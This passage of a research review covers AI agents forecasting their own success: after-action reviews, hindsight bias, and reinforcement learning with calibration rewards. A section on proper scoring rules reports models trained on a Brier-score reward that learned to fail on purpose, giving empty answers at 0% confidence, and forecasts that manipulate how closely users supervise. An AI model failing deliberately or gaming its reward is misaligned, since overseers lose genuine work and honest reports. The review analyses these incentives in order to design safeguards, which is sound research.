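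*Effect of Computer Debriefing on Acquisition and Retention of Learning* reports a randomised trial in which people practised newborn resuscitation on a screen. Those who had a computer-led debriefing scored higher on knowledge and on skills such as teamwork, and they also rated their ability higher. But these are group averages, so they don't show whether the people who became more confident were the ones who became more capable. *Beyond Confidence*, a review of obstetric training, suggests that debriefing could make self-assessment more accurate, because learners can check their impressions against a video or an observer's notes. But it finds that relatively few studies analyse how well confidence matches competence.

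### Reviewing successes as well as failures

Reviews tend to concentrate on what went wrong. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, tested whether reviews work better when they also cover successes. They studied two companies of an elite Israeli army unit during a navigation course. Each soldier memorized a route, then walked it alone and tried to reach about five points without a map. After each exercise, a commander spent roughly 15 minutes reviewing it with him. Commanders in one company asked only about failures and problems, while those in the other also asked which decisions had led to success.

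| Average score | First exercise | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 54 | 66 | 71 |
| Failures and successes | 46 | 64 | 76 |

The company that reviewed both gained 30 points and the other gained 17, although the exercises became harder. This result is only suggestive, because the army let the researchers assign whole companies but not individuals, the company that improved more had started lower, and the difference in improvement was barely statistically significant. The study also had no comparison company without reviews.

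In interviews before the experiment, ten soldiers from each company named about seven causes for a failure but only about four for a success. After a week of reviewing both successes and failures, soldiers in the second company named about seven causes for a success, while those in the first still named four. When the first company began to review successes as well, its number also rose to seven.

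Agents have reason to review their successes because they can succeed despite missing context. Suppose 90% of clients run version A of a database, and an agent always assumes version A without noticing. Its script works 90% of the time on A and 10% on B. In 20 jobs, it will have about 16 successes with clients who run A and about two failures with clients who run B. If the agent reviews only its failures, those two are its only chances to find the assumption. If it also reviews its successes, it could find the assumption in the first job by asking which facts its plan relied on and where it had learned them.

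Reviewing only failures would probably teach an agent to ask too many questions. It is easy to think of a question that might have prevented a failure, so each review adds another one. Successful jobs must be reviewed too, because only they show which questions had answers that changed nothing.

### Hindsight and the written forecast

Knowing the outcome can distort a review through hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper reprinted as Fischhoff (2003). Participants read a short account of an obscure event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and gave the probability of each of four outcomes. Some weren't told how the event had ended. Others were told that one of the four outcomes had occurred, and for most of them this was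 false.

People who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. People told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among those who didn't know. Across 24 such comparisons covering different events and outcomes, people always rated the reported outcome as more likely, by an average of 11 percentage points.

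The outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. One sentence said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, people who believed the British had won rated its relevance 5.8, and those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it 4.1. This matters when reviewing missing context because reviewers have to decide which facts the agent should have recognised as important.

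Trying to avoid the bias doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known. According to *I knew it all along*, the effect persisted in a later study even when people had heard about the bias and been told to avoid it.

The size of hindsight bias is less certain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 work and two failed ones. The successful attempt had 890 participants and found an effect of d = 0.60.

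Hindsight bias is connected to overconfidence. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on the 1975 paper, argues that people who don't notice how much an event has taught them underestimate how much they still have to learn. People who think every past failure was obvious will expect the next one to be easy to foresee.

An agent should write down its forecast and its list of unknowns before it learns the outcome. A Brier score calculated from a reconstructed forecast wouldn't measure the accuracy of the original one. The list shows whether the agent overlooked a missing fact or noticed the gap and carried on. After a failure, the decisive fact is easy to see in the log, so an agent asked what it had been unsure about may well name that fact even if it hadn't noticed the gap beforehand.

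Written records may not remove hindsight bias. One supposed benefit of preregistering a study, which means recording predictions before seeing the data, is protection against this bias. Rubin quotes a 2026 paper by Blank and colleagues, which says that the first empirical test of this idea found no support for it. So a reviewer who has the original forecast may still feel that the outcome was obvious, but the review can use the forecast instead of that feeling.

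All of this evidence comes from people. Language models may not have the same bias, but an agent that reviews its work with the outcome in its context could make the same error.

### Nine contracts in a row

In their contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested how much models learn from their own results. They offered a model nine contracts in sequence, each to write a Python function. For each contract it accepted, the model earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. Before each decision, it forecast its chance of success. It could see all its earlier contracts, its decisions, the code it had submitted and whether that code had worked. The researchers prompted it to remember its failures and treat them as a sign of overconfidence.

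The researchers selected tasks that either all the original models could solve or none could, and used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine contracts. Half the contracts were solvable, so a model that accepted everything would break even on average, as would one that declined everything. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of $0.50 per offer. The researchers adjusted the tasks slightly for two models released later.

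Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to be selective, accepting about half the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models usually did better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

The successful models did not become much better at telling which tasks they could do. AUROC rose only slightly for most models, did not improve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and fell for several smaller ones. Profit can rise anyway. Suppose a model forecasts 90% on half the contracts and 70% on the rest, and can solve 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. It earns nothing on average if it accepts everything, but $0.20 per offer if it accepts only the first group. Its AUROC is 0.70 either way, because being more selective doesn't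 change how it ranks the contracts.

Every model's average forecast also stayed above 50%, although each model could complete only half the contracts. Decisions changed more than forecasts because the models were risk-averse, so a modest fall in confidence led them to decline many more offers. Someone who looked only at profits would overestimate how much the models had learned about their own abilities.

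The experiment gave the models much less to learn from than an after-action review would. After a failure, a model learned only that its code had failed at least one test, not which test or why. This could teach it that it fails often and should lower every forecast, but it gave little help in predicting which tasks it would fail. A model that declined a contract did not find out whether it would have succeeded, so the more contracts it declined, the less evidence it got. The researchers had also switched off hidden reasoning, which left the models little room to work out why they had failed. Since the task descriptions were complete and the models couldn't ask questions, the results concern misjudged ability more than missing context.

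### Agents that keep lessons

Agents that write their own reviews date back to at least 2023, when Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion. After a failed attempt, a Reflexion agent writes a short account of what went wrong and what to try instead. It keeps this text in memory and reads it before the next attempt at the same task, but the model doesn't change. The method improved success on household tasks in a text-based simulation, questions that required looking things up, and programming problems.

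Reflexion depends on knowing whether an attempt has failed. For programming problems, the agent wrote its own tests. If faulty code passed them, it submitted the code and had no failure to reflect on. An agent that overrates its finished work will likewise miss some of the reviews it most needs.

Later systems carry lessons from one task to another. ReasoningBank (Ouyang et al., 2025) has a language model judge whether each attempt succeeded. The system then extracts short, general strategies from both successes and failures and retrieves the relevant ones for new tasks. The researchers measured how often agents completed web and software tasks and how many steps they took.

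Neither project measured whether agents made better forecasts of their own success or asked users better questions. A lesson such as "check the version first" might improve an agent's forecasts and questions as well as its success rate, but a higher success rate alone would not show that the other two had improved. Barkan and colleagues mention a study closer to forecasting, in which Fang and colleagues (2025) put a summary of a model's past successes and failures in its prompt to improve its calibration. An agent that had to forecast and ask questions would need both this record of how often it has been right and Reflexion-style lessons about what to do differently.

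### Reviewing one failed migration

The following scheme is illustrative and untested. It sorts failures caused by missing context into four kinds: the agent did not notice that a fact was missing, noticed but did not ask, asked but misused the answer, or could not have known the fact in advance.

Suppose an agent has to move a client's data to a new server. Its script works 90% of the time on version A of the database and 10% of the time on version B, and the two versions are equally common among its clients. If the agent knows that a client runs B, it can adapt the script to work just as well on B. Before starting, the agent writes down its plan, a 90% forecast of success, and two unknowns: tonight's traffic and how long the client can be offline. It asks about both and gets useful answers, but the script fails when the agent runs it.

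The review takes the Army's questions in order. The script was supposed to copy all the data in one night, but it stopped at a command that the database didn't recognise. The command exists only in version A, and this client runs version B. The client knew this, but nobody had asked. The version isn't on the agent's list of unknowns, so the agent must not have noticed it was missing. The agent should add the version to the list it checks before every migration.

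Before accepting that explanation, the agent can test it in a way that soldiers can't. It can give fresh copies of itself the same task in a test environment and tell only some of them the version. If the copies that know the version succeed about nine times in ten and the others about one time in ten, the missing fact explains the failure. If both groups fail equally often, the agent lacked ability, and asking the client would not have helped. The agent needs to run each condition several times because even the right script sometimes fails.

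The same failed command could have had a different history, which would call for a different change:

| What the agent had recorded | Diagnosis | Next question | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the version; forecast 90% | Not noticed | Ask which version the client runs | 50% until it knows the version |
| Version listed as unknown, but no question; forecast 50% | Noticed but not asked for | Ask before running the script | 50% without an answer, 90% with one |
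| Client replied "version B", but the agent ran the script for A; forecast 90% | Asked for but misused | No new question; check the script against the reply | 70% on B |
| Client correctly replied "version A", but the provider switched to B without notice during the move; forecast 90% | Unknowable in advance | No new question | 88% on A |

The 70% figure is based on an estimate from past jobs that the agent remembers to adapt its script three times in four when a client runs B. Its chance of success is then 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%. If the agent starts to check its script reliably, the forecast can return to 90%. The 88% figure comes from assuming that providers make such a switch in 2% of jobs and that the script then always fails, which gives 0.98 × 90% ≈ 88%.

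The first two rows need different remedies, but they would be hard to tell apart without the written list. If the agent didn't notice the gap, its forecast was 40 points too high, and it needs a better list of possible unknowns. If it did notice, its forecast was correct, but not asking was a poor decision because asking would have raised its chance of success from 50% to 90%.

Not asking can be a reasonable decision even when the job then fails. If the agent had good reason to be 98% sure of version A, a question would have raised its chance of success by only 1.6 points. If that was too little to justify an interruption, the review should not change the agent's rule for when to ask. This is hard to accept after a failure. Ellis and Davidi cite research in which managers treated the outcome as the most important sign of whether a decision was good.

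Lessons also need conditions. "Always ask for the version" would produce needless questions whenever the agent can find the version in a file. A better lesson is to look in the configuration file first and ask the client only if the version isn't there. In later reviews, including those of successful jobs, the agent can then check how often the question changed its plan.

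## Training forecasts against outcomes

An after-action review compares one forecast with one outcome. Reinforcement learning can repeat this comparison thousands of times and adjust the agent after each batch of tasks. But a reward that looks sensible can teach the agent to exaggerate or even to fail on purpose.

### Why squared error rewards honesty

Suppose an agent forecasts its chance of success as c, and the outcome Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reward 1 − (c − Y)² is 1 minus the Brier score of that single forecast. If the agent's real chance, given its information, is p, it can expect:

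p × (1 − (1 − c)²) + (1 − p) × (1 − c²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The forecast appears only in the last term, which is zero when c = p and lowers the reward otherwise. An agent with a 70% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.79 if it forecasts 70%, 0.78 if it forecasts 80%, and 0.70 if it forecasts 100%. The trainer doesn't need to know the real chance, because the outcomes reflect it on average over many tasks.

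Without the squaring, the reward would be 1 − |c − Y|, and the same agent would expect 0.58 for saying 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%, so training would push its forecasts to the extremes. Other proper scoring rules also reward honesty. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several such rules as rewards, using 965 test questions. Every trained version had a lower Brier score and ECE than the original model. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score and AUROC, and training on the logarithmic score gave the lowest ECE.

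### Confidence in single answers

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which has the model state its confidence as well and uses the reward:

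reward = Y − (c − Y)²

A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one earns −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, and the model had no way to ask for the missing context. They then tested it on questions with both paragraphs present and on six unfamiliar datasets.

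| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar data | ECE, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correct answers only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR made the model much better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. The model rewarded only for correct answers stated between 90% and 100% confidence nearly every time. Prompting that model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis. The calibration reward therefore improved calibration more than the prompt did. On unfamiliar data, however, the RLCR model's confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of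 21 points.

RLCR trains a model to state its confidence in a single answer after giving it. An agent deciding whether to start a task instead needs to forecast how a long series of actions will end.

### Forecasts of whole tasks

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, by Ashutosh Hathidara of the software company SAP, applies the same kind of reward to such forecasts. The main experiment uses ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent works by typing commands. Qwen2.5-7B trained for 120 rounds, each with these steps:

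1. The agent attempts each of four tasks six times. With every action, it forecasts whether the whole attempt will succeed.
2. When an attempt ends, its outcome becomes the correct label for every forecast made along the way.
3. Each forecast earns 1 − (c − Y)², plus small rewards for the right format and for the spread of the forecasts.
4. GRPO reinforces the better attempts, counting both success and the quality of the forecasts.

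The labels require no extra attempts, because GRPO already needs several at each task. Hathidara trained four versions with slightly different forecast rewards, and a control rewarded only for success and for stating a forecast in the right format.

| On 128 new tasks | Untrained | Control | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20% | 19% | 19–20% |
| Average forecast, all steps | 48% | 47% | 8–16% |
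| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
| AUROC, first step | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64–0.70 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| The same, between tasks | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85–0.90 |
| The same, within tasks | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59–0.66 |

Much of the fall in ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 comes from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Failed attempts last longer, so only about 5% of all steps belong to successful ones. An agent that forecast a 5.7% chance of success at every step would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained versions had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054, at best slightly better than this constant forecast. In the first three steps, where about 20% of forecasts belong to successful attempts, a constant forecast would score 0.16. The trained versions scored 0.14 to 0.16 and the untrained agent scored 0.23.

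One of the small extra rewards also distorted the forecasts. In one version, this bonus was 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is highest when the forecast c is 50%. It raises the best forecast for a hopeless attempt from zero to 14%, which probably explains why that version's average forecast stayed at 16%.

The AUROC figures show whether the agent learned more than its average success rate. Hathidara split them into a "between tasks" figure, which compares average forecasts for different tasks, and a "within tasks" figure, which compares forecasts for successful and failed attempts at the same task. Training helped the agent recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but did not detectably improve its ability to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Only 7 to 13 tasks allowed a before-and-after comparison of that ability.

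The clearest evidence comes from the first step, before the agent had received any feedback. In a separate check using its most likely output, the untrained agent forecast exactly 50% on all 64 tasks. After training, its first forecasts scored 0.64 to 0.70 at separating likely successes from likely failures, compared with 0.57 for the control. A plausible mechanism is that when all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes every forecast on that task towards zero, including the first.

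The evidence is weaker by the third step. The control also ranked tasks slightly better than the untrained agent, and only one trained version did significantly better than the untrained agent. If a user had let the agent attempt only the half of tasks with the highest early forecasts, 36% would have succeeded before training and 35–36% after it. The agent already ranked whole tasks well once it had looked around, and training mostly let it do so sooner, which would still help a user who has to decide before the work starts.

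Forecasts can also appear informative just because the agent knows how long it has been working. An attempt still running after 25 steps has probably gone wrong. Hathidara tested a rule that ignored the agent's forecasts and ranked earlier steps above later ones. Over all steps, the rule's AUROC was 0.82 on the untrained agent's attempts, compared with 0.74 for the agent's own forecasts. It also beat every trained version. But in the first three steps it scored 0.50, so step counting can't explain the early gains. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task and at the same step, training made no significant difference.

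Results elsewhere are less certain. A 14-billion-parameter model's AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, which could be chance. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, the agent became better at telling its own attempts apart in the first three steps, but the control improved too, so the forecast reward may not be the cause. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the live test was inconclusive because the agent succeeded only 0.9% of the time before training and 1.6% after, leaving only two or three tasks with both a successful and a failed attempt.

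Training on recorded WebShop attempts gave clearer results. Six reward formulas produced AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 without a forecast reward. One of the six, absolute error, rewards exaggeration, which AUROC doesn't measure.

### Certain failure is easy to predict

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecaster has no influence over the event. That assumption holds for weather forecasters, but an agent predicting its own success can improve its score by failing on purpose. Suppose the reward is 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the forecast probability of success and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that honestly forecasts its chance of success, p, receives 1 − p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when success is certain or impossible.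 An agent that could succeed 60% of the time therefore expects 0.76 if it tries, but gets 1 if it does nothing and forecasts 0%.

Damani and colleagues produced this result in practice by taking a model already trained to answer correctly and continuing its training with the Brier score as the only reward. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which brought its accuracy to zero and made its calibration perfect. People can face a similar incentive. In an example from Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), a company runs a prediction market on whether a product will be released successfully, and the market could reward employees for sabotaging the release.

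Rewarding success as well can remove the incentive if the forecast doesn't count for too much. Let λ be the weight on the forecast:

reward = Y − λ(c − Y)²

An honest agent's expected reward is then p − λp(1 − p). Its slope, 1 − λ + 2λp, is smallest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − λ. The expected reward therefore rises with the chance of success p over the whole range from 0 to 1 only if λ is at most 1.

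| Chance of success | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.055 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 90% | 0.855 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

With λ = 2, an agent whose best plan works 40% of the time would get a higher expected reward by failing on purpose. RLCR uses λ = 1, the largest weight that avoids this problem. The expected reward is then p², where p is the agent's chance of success. This gives an agent little reason to improve on hard tasks, since raising its chance from zero to 10% adds only 0.01 to its expected reward.

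An experiment on predicting news events fits this calculation. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models to answer questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. Rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration. Using only what they call the Brier score, which has the same formula as RLCR's reward, hurt exploration on hard questions. Adding the two rewards, which is equivalent to λ = 0.5, gave better results.

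The logarithmic score is never entirely safe, however small its weight, because its penalty for a confident error has no limit. Damani and colleagues showed this with a guessing task in which the model could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic score did so almost every time and got nothing right, while the one trained with the Brier score got 34% right. The incentive doesn't always produce this behaviour, though, since the logarithmic version was still 59.5% accurate on the two-paragraph questions.

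Another safeguard is to let the forecast reward change the model's stated confidence but not its answers. Damani and colleagues tried this too. Accuracy stayed at 62%, but expected calibration error was higher, at 0.08 compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

Neither safeguard covers a forecast that affects the outcome by changing what the user does. If a user supervises an agent more closely after a low forecast, the forecast makes success more likely. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the highest-scoring forecast in such cases is generally not honest. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a related incentive for advisers to steer a decision-maker towards the most predictable action. Developers could avoid both effects during training by hiding the forecast from the user until the attempt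 is over.

### When a forecast reward pays for a question

Rewarding forecasts can also encourage an agent to seek information. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, proves that maximising a proper score is equivalent to minimising the sum of two gaps. The information gap comes from facts the agent did not find, and the reporting gap comes from stating the wrong probability given the facts it found. Forecasts can still improve with fewer searches. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a model trained to research and forecast events reduced its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt while its accuracy rose and its calibration error fell by 31%.

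In the database example, where the script works 90% of the time on version A and 10% on version B, suppose a question costs k. An agent that forecasts honestly then expects:

| What the agent does | Expected reward | Ask if |
|---|---|---|
| Does not ask | 0.5 − 0.25λ | |
| Asks, can't change the script | 0.5 − 0.09λ − k | k < 0.16λ |
| Asks, adapts the script | 0.9 − 0.09λ − k | k < 0.4 + 0.16λ |

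The answer is worth 0.16λ if the agent can't change the script and 0.4 + 0.16λ if it can. With λ = 1 and k = 0.1, the agent should ask in both cases. But when it can't change the script, asking takes up the client's time and improves only the agent's score, and the script still fails half the time.

Such a question does help a client who will use the forecast. If the client again values waiting as much as a 55% chance of success tonight, a client on version A can answer the question and go ahead with a 90% chance instead of waiting. This makes the question worth 17.5 percentage points on average. If the script will run tonight whatever the forecast, the question is worth nothing to the client. The weight λ should therefore reflect how much the user's decisions depend on the forecast.

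Keeping λ at or below 1 prevents deliberate failure but doesn't ensure that the agent asks the most helpful question. Suppose it can ask only one question, either about the version, where it can't act on the answer, or about something else that would always raise its success rate from 50% to 60%. The agent earns 0.16λ for asking about the version and 0.1 + 0.01λ for asking the other question. If λ is above two-thirds, it will ask about the version, and the client will miss out on ten successes in every hundred jobs. At λ = 0.5, it would ask the more useful question.

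The agent also has to use the answer in its forecast to gain the 0.16λ. If it forecasts 80% whatever the client replies and can't change the script, asking only lowers its reward by k. Early in training, the agent could therefore learn to stop asking before it has learned to interpret the answers.

### Work that trains both skills

The nearest published work, *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), is in medicine. It trained one model to play two roles. In one role, the model names the most likely diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. In the other, it reads that assessment and either requests a medical test or gives a final diagnosis. The data came from 2,400 patients, each with one of four abdominal conditions.

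Training alternated between three goals: naming the correct diagnosis, stating calibrated confidence, and reaching a correct diagnosis with inexpensive tests. The researchers found this much more stable than training all three at once. Alternating may help with the problem of answers the agent can't yet use. Average accuracy across the four conditions rose from 64.5% to 81.3%, the expected calibration error of the confidence ratings fell from 0.069 to 0.037, and the average cost of tests fell from $1,522 to $1,296 per patient.

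This shows that one model can learn both to request information and to state calibrated confidence, but not that either skill improves the other. When the researchers removed the role that names a diagnosis, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 78.5% in a version that ignored test costs. But this removed the working diagnosis along with the confidence, so losing the confidence may not explain the drop. The model also requested tests from patient records instead of questioning a user, and it rated its confidence in its current diagnosis, not in eventually succeeding at a task.

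No study appears to have trained an agent both to ask a user for missing context and to forecast its own success, then compared the result with training each skill alone. Some studies come close. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) describes the MedEnv system, whose training combines patient interviews and test ordering with rewards based on confidence and on the final diagnosis. Ding and colleagues gave their agents corrected forecasts and trained them to decide when to look something up, but did not train them to make the forecasts. The reward in Li and colleagues' CIGAsk covers answers and questions but not forecasts.

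### The experiment the proposal needs

Such a comparison needs four versions of the same agent: one trained to ask, one trained to forecast, one trained to do both, and one trained to do neither. All four should train on the same tasks for the same time, with the same reward for success. At test time, each should be allowed to ask questions and required to state a forecast before starting work. In the version trained only to forecast, the forecast reward should affect only the forecast, or it might also teach the agent to ask.

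The database example shows what to look for. Suppose the agent can adapt its script to version B in half its jobs but not in the other half, and knows which jobs are which. Before training, it never asks and always forecasts 80%. If training worked perfectly, the results would be:

| Arm | Success | Forecasts | ECE | AUROC | Questions per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
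| Asking only | 70% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Forecasting only | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both | 70% | 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Forecasting only, told the version | 70% | 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |

Each measure would be misleading alone. Training the agent only to ask lowers its ECE by 20 points, even though its forecasts never change. Training it only to forecast brings ECE to zero, but it still can't tell which jobs will fail. AUROC improves only when the agent learns both skills, because it then asks for the version and uses it in its forecast. The best evidence for training the skills together would be a gain larger than the sum of the gains from training each one alone.

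The last row is a control that asks no questions. For each task, it should receive exactly the replies that the agent trained in both skills obtained. Deng and colleagues included a similar condition by giving an agent the user's full request, but that also supplies facts nobody asked about, so it shows the most that better questions could achieve. If the control forecasts as well as the agent trained in both skills, the benefit came from the facts. If it does worse, learning to ask must have taught the other agent something more, such as how to recognise when a fact is still missing.

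Much of the experimental setup already exists. In ALFWorld, Matsnev prompts an agent to report its confidence and whether the user has probably left a preference unstated. Researchers could hide such preferences from the agent, give them to a simulated user, and train the agent with Hathidara's method. The simulators in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) could also serve as a template. They are fully predictable and come with a program that identifies the best next step, so researchers can measure separately which information an agent requests, when it stops asking, and what it does next.

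Computing time should not be a serious obstacle at this scale. One of Hathidara's ALFWorld runs took about eight hours on a single graphics processor, so five runs of each arm would take about 160 hours, not counting the simulated user. Repeated runs are important because Hathidara trained each live version only once. The tasks also need to be ones the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, or the experiment will be as inconclusive as the one on WebShop.
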